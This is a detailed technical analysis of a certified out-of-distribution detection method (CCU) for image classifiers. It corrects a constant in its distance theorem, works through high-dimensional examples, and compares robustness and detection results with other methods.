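The training set enters the proof only at this last step, and the proof never assumes that the mixtures fit the training data. If the centres are badly placed, d(x*, μ) is large and the guarantee starts farther out, but it still holds. The network can be anything that returns probabilities, even a badly trained classifier, and the distance can be any measure that obeys the triangle inequality.

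### Why the out-distribution components must be wider

The sign of a depends on the widths θ and σ. If θ is smaller than σ, a is negative, so the term −at² grows with distance. The density ratio then goes to infinity, and the cap on confidence rises to 1.

The table uses one input dimension, two classes, λ = 1 and one component per mixture, with both components centred at 0. The in-distribution component has width 1, and the other width, θ, varies. The middle column shows the highest confidence the CCU formula allows at a distance of 3, for any network. The last column shows the distance from the centre beyond which the proof caps confidence at 0.55, which corresponds to ε = 0.1. These distances include the missing √2.

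| Out-distribution width θ | Highest possible confidence at distance 3 | Distance at which the 0.55 cap starts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999999 | never |
| 1 | 0.75 | never |
| 1.01 | 0.74 | 15.3 |
| 1.1 | 0.67 | 5.26 |
| 2 | 0.532 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 0.528 | 2.81 |
| 10 | 0.552 | 3.05 |

A width of 1.01 is enough for the theorem, but the cap then starts more than five times as far out as with a width of 2. Beyond a width of about 3, that distance grows again because a very wide curve has little density near the data.

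The condition is stricter than it needs to be. Since the proof can use any one out-distribution component, a single component wider than every in-distribution component would be enough for the limit. It matters more that one in-distribution component that is too wide can destroy the guarantee, even if it has very little weight. Suppose the in-distribution density in the same example is 99% a curve of width 1 and 1% a curve of width 3, while the out-distribution has width 2. At a distance of 5, confidence can't exceed 0.52, so the classifier appears to behave as intended. At a distance of 10, confidence can reach 0.94, which a test on inputs at moderate distances would miss.

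Meinke and Hein prevent this by requiring every θ to be at least twice the largest σ, which makes Δ at least 3. The factor in square brackets in the theorem is then at most 1.24, and θ/√Δ is at most 1.155σ. Without this rule, a θ only slightly above σ would satisfy the theorem's conditions but make the distance very large, as the row for 1.01 shows.

The condition is an assumption that the developer builds into the model, and the data provide little support for it. The training images and outliers all have pixel values between 0 and 1, so neither collection contains anything very far away. Far from the data, the ratio depends only on how two sets of bell curves extrapolate, and the developer has chosen which set has the heavier tails. The theorem therefore proves that the classifier's confidence is low far from the training data, but not that inputs there are foreign, although that is usually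 a reasonable assumption. An advantage of imposing the condition is that anyone who has the trained model can check it by comparing 100 widths with 100 others.

### Checking the constants

The algebra is short enough to redo by hand. Since Δ = (θ² − σ²)/σ², the coefficient a equals Δ/(2θ²), which gives

$$\frac{1}{a} = \frac{2\theta^2}{\Delta}$$

Substituting this into the simplified bound gives three terms:

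- b/a = 2δ/Δ, which matches the theorem.
- √(c/a) = δ/√Δ, which also matches.
- √(L/a) = (θ/√Δ)·√(2L), where the theorem has (θ/√Δ)·√L.

The appendix works out the first two terms line by line but goes straight to the final formula for the last one, and the 2 is lost there. The corrected condition is

$$d(z,x^*) \ge d(x^*,\mu) + d(\mu,\nu)\left[\frac{2}{\Delta}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\right] + \theta\sqrt{\frac{2L}{\Delta}}$$

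The same one-dimensional example shows that the printed version is false. Let σ = 1 and θ = 2, with both centres and a training point at 0, so that the first two terms vanish. The constant α is twice β, so L = log(10 × 2) = 2.996, and θ/√Δ = 2/√3 = 1.155. The printed distance is therefore 1.155 × √2.996 = 2.00.

At that distance the density ratio is 2e^(−1.5), or about 0.447, and the weight on the network is 0.447/1.447 = 0.309. A network that is certain of its answer gets a confidence of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.309 = 0.65, well above the promised 0.55. With the √2 included, the distance is 2.83, the ratio is 0.1 and confidence is at most 0.545. The cap reaches 0.55 at a distance of 2.78, so in this case the corrected theorem is nearly as tight as possible.

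With the corrected formula, tightening the margin ε from 0.1 to 0.001 in this example increases the distance only from 2.83 to 4.50.

The theorem in the main text also appears to leave out λ, which the appendix includes. This doesn't affect the paper's experiments, where λ = 1, but it would matter to a developer who expects few foreign inputs. With λ = 0.05, or one foreign input for every twenty ordinary ones, the correct distance in the example is 4.00. Leaving λ out gives 2.83, where confidence can reach 0.83. For λ above 1 the omission is harmless, because it only makes the stated distance longer than necessary.

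The appendix contains several smaller slips, none of which affects the result:

- An equals sign stands where the proof replaces the network's probability with 1, which should be an inequality.
- The quadratic inequality has b²/2 where it should have c. The solution on the next line uses c correctly.
- An extra b/2a appears in one line near the end and is gone from the final formula.
- Both the theorem and the proof define the out-distribution component as the one that contributes least at z (an "arg min"), although the proof's bound uses the one that contributes most. Either choice is valid, since the whole sum is larger than any of its terms, but the least-contributing component can give a much longer distance than necessary.

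### When the missing factor matters

The simplifications in the proof make the distance longer than necessary, which can hide the missing √2. In the next table, the out-distribution centre moves away from the in-distribution centre in the same example. The input lies on the opposite side, where the triangle inequality is exact. The guaranteed cap on confidence is 0.55 throughout.

| Distance between centres | Printed distance | Highest possible confidence there | Corrected distance | Highest possible confidence there |
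|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 0.65 | 2.83 | 0.545 |
| 0.5 | 2.62 | 0.59 | 3.45 | 0.518 |
| 1 | 3.24 | 0.545 | 4.07 | 0.506 |

Once the centres are one unit apart, the printed distance happens to be long enough, because splitting the square root into separate terms lengthens it by almost exactly as much as the missing factor shortens it.

Training data that spread out around the centre have a similar effect. Suppose the training points are at −1 and 1 instead of at 0. For an input on the right, the nearest training point is 1, which is one unit from the centre. The printed condition then requires the input to be at least 1 + 2.00 units beyond that point, that is, at 4.00 or more, where confidence is at most 0.5025. The corrected condition requires the input to be at 4.83 or more, although 2.83 would be enough.

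In high dimensions the error is larger, but the same slack usually makes up for it. For example, with bell curves of widths 1 and 2 that share a centre in 3,072 dimensions, ten classes and ε = 0.1, the printed distance is 53.3 and the corrected one is 75.4 if a training point lies exactly at the centre. At 53.3 the density ratio is about e^1062, so there is effectively no cap on confidence. But points drawn from a bell curve of width 1 in that many dimensions lie about 55 from its centre, and the theorem adds this distance to the one it requires. An input that moves out in a random direction then has to be about 94 from the centre before the printed condition applies, which is more than the 75.4 it needs.

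So the printed theorem fails when a training point is close to a mixture centre and an input is far from the other training points, but it often holds otherwise. A developer who wants a certified distance needs the corrected formula or, better, the unsimplified solution of the quadratic, which is just as easy to compute and gives a shorter distance. In the example with centres one unit apart, it gives 3.24 instead of 4.07.

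Meinke and Hein revised the preprint once, in February 2020, and its version history up to April 2025 lists no later correction. The proceedings entry for their conference paper shows no erratum either. The Tübingen dissertation *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Classifiers* (2023) develops two certified methods. Its abstract describes the first, which matches CCU, as ensuring low confidence "on data very far away", and this is correct whatever the value of the constant.

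The misprint doesn't affect the paper's experiments. They use a separate result, the ball certificate, which bounds the two mixtures directly around a chosen input and doesn't use the closed formula for distance.

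## How far must an input be before the guarantee applies?

In a simplified CCU model for small colour photographs, confidence is close to uniform for inputs more than about 94 widths from a typical training image. One width is the σ of the in-distribution bell curve. For comparison, two training images are about 78 widths apart. The corrected theorem requires 131 widths because its proof allows for an arrangement that almost never occurs. Because of how CCU measures distance, faint pixel noise can push a photograph past the boundary, while a completely white picture can stay well inside it.

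### One component of each kind in 3,072 dimensions

A 32 by 32 colour photograph has 3,072 dimensions. In this example, one in-distribution component has width σ, and one out-distribution component has the same centre and width 2σ, the smallest width Meinke and Hein's rule allows. With ten classes, λ = 1 and ε = 0.1, confidence must be at most 0.11. All distances below are in units of σ.

1. Compare the peaks. The height of a bell curve at its centre is proportional to one over its width, once for every dimension. Doubling the width therefore lowers the peak by a factor of $2^{3072}$, whose natural logarithm is 3,072 × 0.6931 = 2,129.3.
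2. Compare the slopes. At distance d, the logarithm of the narrow curve has fallen by d²/2 and that of the wide curve by d²/8. The log density ratio is therefore 2,129.3 − 0.375d².
3. Set the target. A cap of 0.11 requires a ratio of at most 1/89, whose logarithm is −4.5.
4. Solve for d. This gives d² = (2,129.3 + 4.5)/0.375 = 5,690, so d = 75.4.

Suppose the training images come from the in-distribution curve. An image's squared distance from the centre is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 1, so the distance is close to √3072 = 55.4. Its standard deviation is only 0.7, so almost all the images lie in a thin shell around the centre. The difference between two images has twice the variance of a single image in every dimension, so two images are about √6144 = 78.4 apart.

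In this many dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. By Pythagoras' theorem, an input 75.4 from the centre and a training image 55.4 from the centre are therefore about √(5,690 + 3,072) = 93.6 apart. Even the nearest of 50,000 training images would be about 90 from the input.

In the theorem, θ = 2, Δ = 3 and L = log(90 × $2^{3072}$) = 2,133.8. With the missing factor restored, the last term is 2 × √(2 × 2,133.8/3) = 75.4, which agrees with the direct calculation. But the theorem then adds the distance between the training image and the centre, for a total of 130.9. That total would be the true distance only if the nearest training image lay directly across the centre from the input.

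| Point | Distance from the centre | Distance from a typical training image |
|---|---|---|
| The centre | 0 | 55.4 |
| Another training image | 55.4 | 78.4 |
| Where confidence is at most 0.11 | 75.4 | 93.6 |
| Where the corrected theorem applies | 118.5 | 130.9 |

The gap widens when the two components have different centres. If the out-distribution centre is 55 widths away, the region where confidence can exceed 0.11 is still a ball, but it is larger and shifted away from the out-distribution centre. It ends about 66 widths from the in-distribution centre on the side facing the other component and about 102 widths on the opposite side. The theorem's middle term adds 68 widths, so the corrected theorem applies only beyond 199 widths from the nearest training image. Solving the quadratic without the simplifications gives 102 widths from the in-distribution centre, which is exact on the side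 where the region extends furthest.

### Why the drop is almost a step

If the two components again share a centre, the highest possible confidence falls from 0.99 at a distance of 75.27 widths to 0.11 at 75.43 widths. This 0.16-width interval is less than a quarter of the normal variation in the training images' distance from the centre. In practice, CCU with these two components either leaves the network's probabilities almost unchanged or replaces them with an equal split.

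The drop is this sharp because the log density ratio falls by 0.75d for each further width. At the boundary that is about 56, so moving out another tenth of a width divides the ratio by nearly 300. For the same reason, the margin hardly affects the distance. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.001 moves the boundary only from 75.43 to 75.51, whereas the same change moved it from 2.83 to 4.50 in the previous section's one-dimensional example. The number of classes, λ and the mixture weights also enter through their logarithms, which are tiny next to 2,129. Making an in-distribution component's weight a hundred times larger would push the boundary out by less than 0.1.

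With θ = 2σ, the boundary lies at about 1.36√D widths, where D is the number of dimensions. That is 38 widths for a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale digit and 527 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. The drop gets thinner as the boundary moves out, and is about 0.02 widths thick for the photograph.

The ratio of the two widths, θ/σ, also matters. The table shows where the highest possible confidence reaches 0.99 and 0.11 for different values of this ratio in 3,072 dimensions.

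| θ/σ | Distance where the cap is 0.99 | Distance where the cap is 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 51.45 | 59.65 |
| 1.1 | 57.64 | 58.53 |
| 1.5 | 66.84 | 67.08 |
| 2 | 75.27 | 75.43 |
| 4 | 95.27 | 95.37 |

As θ approaches σ, the boundary moves into the shell where the training images lie, and the drop widens. At a θ/σ ratio of 1.01, a typical training image can't get a confidence above 0.62 even if the network is certain of its label. A ratio of 2 leaves a gap of 20 widths between the shell and the boundary. A larger ratio would protect in-distribution images better but leave a larger region where nothing limits the network's confidence. In a real mixture, every θ must be at least twice the widest σ, so the ratio is higher than 2 for the narrower in-distribution components.

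Real photographs fit the simplified model less well. In that model, an in-distribution image beyond the boundary would be 28 standard deviations outside the shell, which never happens. Meinke and Hein counted the test images to which CCU gave less than 1.1 times the uniform confidence. They found none among the handwritten digits or clothing pictures, 0.08% among the house numbers, 1.30% in CIFAR-100 and 5.29% in CIFAR-10, or 529 of its 10,000 test images. CCU gives these 529 images nearly the same confidence as pure noise, although their predicted labels stay the same.

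One likely reason is that photographs vary much more in their distance from the average image than points drawn from a bell curve do. If few eigenvalues need raising, rescaling by the covariance matrix fixes the average squared distance at about 3,072 whatever the shape of the data, but it doesn't fix the spread around that average. A picture with unusually fine detail could therefore lie far outside the shell.

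### The average image gets no protection

At the centre of the two curves, the density ratio is $e^{2129}$, or about $10^{925}$. The network's weight w is effectively 1, so CCU's prediction there is almost identical to the network's. Changing this would require a λ of about $10^{925}$, which would also give every training image uniform confidence.

Yet no training image lies near the centre. An image from the in-distribution curve has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of falling within 50 widths of it. The centre is the average of the images, so it is a blur that doesn't look like any of them. Meinke and Hein initialise their mixture with the EM algorithm, a standard fitting procedure that places each centre at a weighted average of the images it represents. A real CCU model therefore has up to 100 such points instead of one. The network may well be unsure about a blur, but the density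 models don't guarantee this.

Measuring the distance to the nearest training image instead of to a centre wouldn't solve this. The average image is about 55 widths from every training image, while a new in-distribution image is about 75 widths from the nearest of the 50,000. Any distance threshold that accepts the new image therefore also accepts the average image.

Radial-basis-function networks, the older design for which Hein and colleagues proved low confidence far from the data, have this difficulty too. Each logit is a sum of terms $\alpha_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\|x-x_l\|^2}$, with one bump around every training image $x_l$. Their theorem keeps every class probability within ε of 1/M if the distance r to the nearest training image satisfies

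$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{A}{\log(1+M\epsilon)}$$

where A is the largest total difference between two classes' coefficients. Here ε is added to 1/M, so a cap of 0.11 for ten classes means ε = 0.01. If each of 50,000 training images contributes a difference of 10, A is 500,000, and the condition holds once every bump has fallen to about a five-millionth of its peak.

The network can classify a new image 75 widths from its nearest neighbour only if its bumps are still sizeable at that distance. If they have fallen to a tenth of their peak there, the guarantee starts at about 194 widths. With bumps this wide, all 50,000 are at 28% of their peak at the average image. The contributions of different classes may cancel there, but the theorem doesn't show that they do.

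### What CCU's distance measures

All these numbers are in units of CCU's data-adapted distance, which divides a change in the image by how much the training images vary in that direction. After this rescaling, the training images have a variance of about 1 in every direction, so a single component fitted to them would have a width close to 1, and 75 widths would be about 75 units.

Suppose the training photographs vary most in overall brightness, with a standard deviation of 0.15 on the pixel scale from 0 to 1, and the average image is a uniform mid-grey. A completely white picture differs from the average by 0.5 in every pixel, which is 0.5/0.15 or about 3.3 units. The training images are 55 units from the centre, so the in-distribution model gives the white picture a higher density than any photograph. A real covariance matrix would give a somewhat different figure, since its main direction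 won't be exactly uniform brightness, but the white picture would probably still be well inside the boundary.

Adding a faint checkerboard to a training image, with neighbouring pixels alternately lighter and darker, can move it past the boundary. If the training images contain almost no such pattern, its variance sits at CCU's floor, where a change counts 1,000 times as much as an equally large change in brightness. A checkerboard of two grey levels out of 255, which a viewer would hardly notice, then counts as a move of 52 units, nearly perpendicular to the image's offset from the centre. The image ends up √(55.4² + 52.3²) = 76 units from the centre, just past the boundary, and gets uniform confidence.

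Plain Euclidean distance would rank white images and noise in the opposite order. Suppose the training pixels have a standard deviation of 0.25 around mid-grey, so that a spherical component has a width of 0.25. The next table gives the distance of a white image and a noise image from the average image under each measure. The noise image has every pixel value picked at random between 0 and 1.

| Picture | Euclidean distance, in widths | Data-adapted distance, in widths |
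|---|---|---|
| White | 111 | about 3 |
| Noise | 64 | at least 347 if 100 directions are at the floor |

With the Euclidean distance, the white picture would be beyond the boundary at 75 and the noise would be inside it. CCU's distance works much better for noise, because five directions at the floor are enough to put a typical noise image beyond the boundary. However, smooth pictures of any subject stay near the centre.

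The matrix C comes only from in-distribution images, so it contains no information about which directions separate them from anything else. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) studied the same kind of distance, usually called the Mahalanobis distance, in the features of four networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of photos in 1,000 classes. Keeping only the directions that worked best for a particular OOD dataset raised AUC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, and finding them required images from that dataset. CCU's out-distribution images help to train the network and the mixtures, but C stays fixed during training, so they can't change which directions the distance emphasises.

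Another approach is to treat the low-variance directions separately. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) combines features from several layers of a network and splits each input into a part along the main directions of the training data and a remainder. The first part's score is a Mahalanobis distance, and the remainder's is its plain squared length, so no factor of 1,000 arises. Because the method multiplies the two scores, an input that is far out along the main directions but has no remainder gets a score of zero, the most ordinary score possible. The method gives no guarantee about confidence, although Krumpl and colleagues report that it had the best average AUC of the methods they compared on natural, medical and industrial images.

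CCU's sensitivity to fine noise is a problem when a real photograph is slightly damaged. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark for OOD detection, includes tests that count corrupted photographs as in-distribution, because a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog. A CCU classifier may well label a noisy photograph of a dog correctly. But if the noise takes the photograph past the boundary, the classifier's confidence will be the same as for an image of pure noise.

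### Images cannot go to infinity

When pixel values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, every 32 by 32 colour image lies in a 3,072-dimensional box with sides of length 1. A classifier can therefore assign full confidence to its predictions on every possible image and still satisfy a guarantee that holds only in the limit of infinite distance from the training data.

This can happen with CCU. In the brightness example, the smallest standard deviation the floor allows is 0.0083 in raw pixel units, and the longest diagonal of the box is 55.4, so no two images can be more than about 6,700 units apart in the data-adapted distance. If the two components had widths of 100 and 200 instead of 1 and 2, the boundary would be about 7,540 units from the centre. Confidence would still approach 1/M at infinity, as proved, but no valid image would be far enough away for the guarantee to apply.

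A distance guarantee lets the developer see this by comparing the stated distance with the size of the box. Meinke and Hein's noise experiments provide some evidence that part of the box is covered for real CCU models. They took 200 noise images for each of five datasets and, around every one, found a ball where confidence provably stays below 1.1/M. Each noise image is a random point in the box, so 200 successes out of 200 imply, with 95% statistical confidence, that at least 98.5% of the box's volume is covered.

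We can infer little from that percentage about the pictures a camera might produce, because almost all of the box's volume consists of images that look like static. Photographs take up so little of it that the remaining 1.5% could easily contain every photograph ever taken, whether or not its subject belongs to one of the classes.

### "Near" and "far" in benchmarks

Researchers who test OOD detection use "near" and "far" in a different sense. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, defines near-OOD datasets as those that differ from the in-distribution data only in what the pictures show. Far-OOD datasets also differ clearly in style. Zhang and colleagues kept the two groups in version 1.5. When CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution dataset, the near group consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show other objects, and the far group consists of handwritten digits, house numbers,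 textures and scenes.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes were too many to sort datasets by subject, so Zhang and colleagues sorted them by how well existing detectors did on each, calling the hard datasets near and the easy ones far. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses these groups. When a detector does better on ImageNet's far group than on its near group, this is partly because the groups were defined by detector performance.

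The next table shows AUCs from Zhang and colleagues for detecting OOD inputs using the confidence of an ordinarily trained network. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet.

| In-distribution | AUC on near-OOD | AUC on far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.3% | 77.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.3% | 90.1% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 85.2% |

For CIFAR-100, the far group is harder to detect than the near group, even with outlier exposure, which raises AUC to 88.3% on the near group but only to 81.4% on the far group. So images whose content is farther from the training data aren't always easier to detect.

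The difference can also be much larger. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports results for a detector based on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a common feature space. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, the detector's AUC is 100.00% on handwritten digits and 91.81% on CIFAR-100. At a threshold that keeps 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, it wrongly accepts none of the digits and 37% of the CIFAR-100 images as in-distribution.

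Researchers don't always agree on which datasets are near-OOD and which are far-OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* lists iNaturalist (photographs of plants and animals) and OpenImage-O (varied photographs) as far-OOD for ImageNet. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists both as near-OOD.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) replaces these judgments with four measures of how close each OOD dataset is to the in-distribution dataset in CLIP's feature space, then uses a clustering algorithm to sort the OOD datasets into near, mid and far. The house numbers are in the mid group for both CIFAR datasets but in the far group for Tiny ImageNet, so the label depends on the in-distribution dataset as well as on the OOD dataset. Three versions of CLIP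 give largely the same order of datasets on three of the four measures, but not on the one that compares images with class names. These distances compare whole datasets, so they don't give a threshold for a single image.

CCU's distance would probably order the benchmark datasets quite differently. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from Tiny Images and have almost the same pixel statistics, so most CIFAR-100 images should lie about as far from the centre as ordinary CIFAR-10 images do. Close-ups of house numbers are usually smoother than photographs of animals, with less of the fine detail that CCU's distance magnifies. Many of these "far" images could therefore lie closer to the centre than the training images, in the region where the density models leave the network's confidence unchanged.

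## Does the guarantee survive attack, and does it help on realistic inputs?

CCU's low confidence on noise survives attack because the proof covers whole regions of inputs. In Meinke and Hein's experiments, an optimiser searched large regions around noise images for high confidence. It found none for CCU but did for most other methods. On realistic pictures, CCU detects OOD inputs about as well as outlier exposure, which uses no density models, and small changes to a picture fool both.

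### A cap on confidence for a whole ball

The ball certificate, Corollary 3.1 in Meinke and Hein, caps the confidence at every point within distance R of an input x₀. The CCU formula already limits confidence through the density ratio, so it is enough to find an upper bound b on that ratio over the ball.

1. Bound the in-distribution density from above. By the triangle inequality, no point in the ball is closer to the centre $\mu_k$ than $d(x_0,\mu_k) - R$. If the ball contains the centre, the smallest possible distance is 0. Call this lower limit $\underline{d}_k$.
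2. Bound the out-distribution density from below. No point in the ball is farther from the centre $\nu_l$ than $d(x_0,\nu_l) + R$. Call this upper limit $\overline{d}_l$.
3. Divide the first bound by the second:

$$b(R) = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\underline{d}_k/\sigma_k\right)^2}}{\sum_l \beta_l\, e^{-\frac{1}{2}\left(\overline{d}_l/\theta_l\right)^2}}$$

4. Put b in place of the density ratio in the cap on confidence:

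$$\max_{d(x,x_0)\le R} p(y|x) \le \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{1+Mb/\lambda}{1+b/\lambda}$$

The proof is correct, although one printed line subtracts a distance from itself where it should subtract d(x, x₀) from d(x₀, μ_k). Unlike the distance guarantee, the result makes no assumption about the widths and doesn't refer to the training data.

### Finding the radius by bisection

A developer usually starts with the cap and wants the largest ball that satisfies it. For a cap of ν/M, rearranging the last formula gives

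$$b(R) = \lambda\,\frac{\nu-1}{M-\nu}$$

With ν = 1.1, ten classes and λ = 1, the right-hand side is 1/89, the same threshold as before. There is no formula for R, but b always increases with R, so at most one radius satisfies the equation. To find it by bisection, the developer takes one radius that is too small and one that is too large, tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the answer and repeats. Twenty rounds shrink the interval about a millionfold.

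The method fails if b(0) is above the target, because then the formula can't certify even x₀. Meinke and Hein never encountered this with noise images.

The bound is conservative. In the previous section's simplified model, the two components share a centre, a noise image lies about 347 widths from it, and confidence exceeds 0.11 only within 75 widths of it. The true safe radius around the noise image is therefore about 272 widths, but the certificate gives only 110 because it combines the point of the ball nearest to the centre with the point farthest from it, on the opposite side. The bound is tight only when x₀ lies on the straight line between the two centres, μ and ν, because the point of the ball nearest to μ is then also the farthest from ν.

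These balls are round in CCU's data-adapted distance but extremely stretched in pixel space. In the simplified model, 110 widths along the brightness direction would change every pixel by about 16, and pixel values only run from 0 to 1. An attacker can therefore change the brightness freely. Along the directions at CCU's variance floor, 110 widths amount to about four grey levels out of 255 per pixel. So the attacker can lay almost any smooth pattern over the noise but has to leave most of the fine static in place. This fits Meinke and Hein's observation that the highest-confidence images in a ball are sometimes quite far from the original noise image.

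### Attacking ten methods inside the balls

Meinke and Hein attacked ten methods, including CCU, inside the certified balls around the 200 noise images per dataset from the previous section. Each ball was the largest the corollary allows for a confidence cap of 1.1/M. The attack repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises the method's confidence, then pulls it back into the ball and the valid pixel range. It takes 500 steps from each of 50 random starting points. An attack succeeds if it reaches a confidence above the method's median confidence on in-distribution images.

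The table shows the success rate in percent, with the AUC for separating the attacked noise from in-distribution images in brackets. ACET is a training method from Hein and colleagues that searches around each outlier, and the outliers here come from Tiny Images. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network several times with random units switched off, and the GAN method trains the classifier on outliers from a generative network.

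| In-distribution | Plain | Outlier exposure | Dropout | GAN | ACET | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100 (1.4) | 100 (35.2) | 99.0 (8.6) | 43.5 (54.4) | 0 (100) | 0 (100) |
| Clothing | 100 (0.0) | 100 (35.7) | 72.5 (47.1) | 99.0 (39.5) | 0 (100) | 0 (100) |
| House numbers | 100 (0.0) | 100 (0.0) | 73.5 (34.1) | 0 (100) | 3.0 (96.5) | 0 (100) |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 (0.0) | 100 (0.0) | 90.5 (23.9) | 100 (25.3) | 0 (99.9) | 0 (100) |
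| CIFAR-100 | 100 (0.1) | 100 (2.5) | 100 (17.3) | 89.5 (15.3) | 3.5 (95.8) | 0 (100) |

The attack also succeeded on every noise image against the other four methods: a five-network ensemble, evidential deep learning (which replaces the softmax), ODIN (which rescales the logits and slightly changes the input), and a detector that uses the Mahalanobis distance in the network's features. Most of these methods detect unaltered noise well. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, outlier exposure's AUC on uniform noise fell from 98.8% to 0.0% after the attack.

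ACET is the only rival that comes close on all five datasets. It failed on six of the 200 noise images for house numbers and seven for CIFAR-100. But it has no proven guarantee, so its good results only mean that this attack didn't find anything worse. When Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET on CIFAR-10 and ran stronger attacks on real pictures, with changes of at most 0.01 per pixel, its AUC fell to between 3.7% and 4.6% on the three picture datasets. They used a different attack region and different outliers, so this doesn't contradict the table, but it does show how much an empirical result can depend on the attack.

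### Is the test fair to the other methods?

Meinke and Hein chose the balls by computing where CCU's confidence is provably low, so the corollary guarantees its perfect score on this test, as they acknowledge. Any method with a certificate would score perfectly on regions chosen this way from its own certificate.

The shape of the regions matters too. Meinke and Hein trained a version of ACET on attacked uniform noise. It did much worse than the version trained on Tiny Images, with attack success rates of 95.5% on house numbers, 64.5% on CIFAR-10 and 96.5% on CIFAR-100. They attribute this to the kind of changes it had learned to resist, which were up to 0.3 in each pixel. The set of such changes overlaps very little with CCU's stretched balls.

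The dropout and GAN methods were also at a disadvantage because they used an older network design, with a test error of 11.7% on CIFAR-10 compared with 5.6% for the plain model.

Still, the failures are real. Every ball starts from pure static, which belongs to no class, and Meinke and Hein checked that none of the balls contains a training or test image. A classifier that is more confident there than on a typical photograph of a cat is faulty, no matter how someone found the region. The balls do allow smooth patterns on top of the static, though, so some may contain a faint picture of a dog behind heavy noise, and it's debatable whether a classifier should call that a dog.

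The test is good evidence that the other methods have confident regions close to noise, but weak evidence that CCU is more robust overall, because it did not attack CCU in regions that suited another method. Later papers did, and got very different results.

### What the cap guarantees for detection

A cap of 1.1/M is only useful for detection if in-distribution images get more confidence than that. As the previous section reported, 5.29% of CIFAR-10 test images don't. This matters if one distrusts the attack and assumes that every ball really does contain a point at exactly 1.1/M. Each test image above the cap then still beats all the noise images, and each test image below it loses to all of them. The guaranteed AUC is therefore 100% minus the share of test images below the cap:

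- 94.71% for CIFAR-10
- 98.70% for CIFAR-100
- 99.92% for house numbers
- 100% for digits and clothing

Meinke and Hein write that these figures beat every other method's measured AUC on both CIFAR datasets. Their table supports this for CIFAR-100 but not for CIFAR-10, where ACET's AUC is 99.9%. They also call ACET's result on house numbers perfect, but it is 96.5% in the table.

The guaranteed figures rest on a very pessimistic assumption. The attack never pushed CCU's confidence above its lowest confidence on the test images, which is 10.01% for CIFAR-10. The certificate allows 11%, so almost all of its margin above the 10% minimum appears to come from looseness in the bound.

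### Ordinary pictures

Most OOD inputs in practice won't be attacked noise. Meinke and Hein also ran the standard test, in which the detector must separate unaltered in-distribution images from images in another dataset. The table gives AUCs in percent for some of their pairs. The smoothed noise consists of test images with shuffled pixels, blurred by a random amount.

| In-distribution | OOD inputs | Plain | Outlier exposure | CCU |
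|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.3 | 95.3 | 94.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet photographs | 87.5 | 94.7 | 93.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 95.8 | 98.8 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 96.8 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.6 | 81.6 | 80.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed noise | 73.4 | 86.9 | 94.6 |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 89.2 | 95.8 | 92.0 |

CCU distinguishes CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 far better than the plain network does, but outlier exposure, which uses no density models, does better still. Both methods train the network to give uniform confidence on Tiny Images, so the gain on photographs comes from that training and not from CCU's mixture density models. Adding the mixture models to the plain network would be a cleaner test, but none of the ten methods does this.

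The mixtures seem to help with noise. CCU gets 100.0% on uniform noise for all five datasets, while outlier exposure drops to 97.6% for clothing. On smoothed noise, CCU is 7.7 points ahead for CIFAR-100 but slightly behind for CIFAR-10 and house numbers.

Meinke and Hein conclude that CCU loses neither accuracy nor detection performance. The accuracy claim is roughly right for CIFAR-10, where the test error is 5.8% for CCU, 5.6% for the plain network and 4.7% for outlier exposure. It is less accurate for CIFAR-100, where the errors are 25.9%, 23.3% and 24.7% respectively. Since the mixtures leave a finished network's predictions unchanged, any real loss of accuracy must come from the training.

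### Small changes to real pictures

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, tested CCU on a kind of attack it wasn't designed for. Two of the three had also written the CCU paper. They trained a new CCU model with the public code and their own network, then let an attacker change every pixel of an OOD picture slightly. For CIFAR-10 the limit was 0.01, or about two and a half grey levels out of 255, which is hardly visible.

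Their opening example is a photograph of a chimpanzee from CIFAR-100, shown to classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has no chimpanzee class. The plain network is 100% confident that it is a dog. The other classifiers do much better at first:

| Classifier | Confidence in "dog", original | Confidence in "dog", altered |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 100% |
| Outlier exposure | 15% | 100% |
| CCU | 18% | 99% |
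| ACET | 12% | 13% |

The altered picture came from an attack on the outlier exposure model but also fooled CCU, so an attacker wouldn't need access to the CCU model.

With ten classes, the CCU formula gives 99% confidence only if the weight on the network's prediction is at least 0.989. With λ = 1, this means the altered chimpanzee's density under the in-distribution mixture was about 89 or more times its density under the out-distribution mixture, so the network's prediction passed through almost unchanged. The low confidence on the original probably came from the network's outlier training, which the attack got around.

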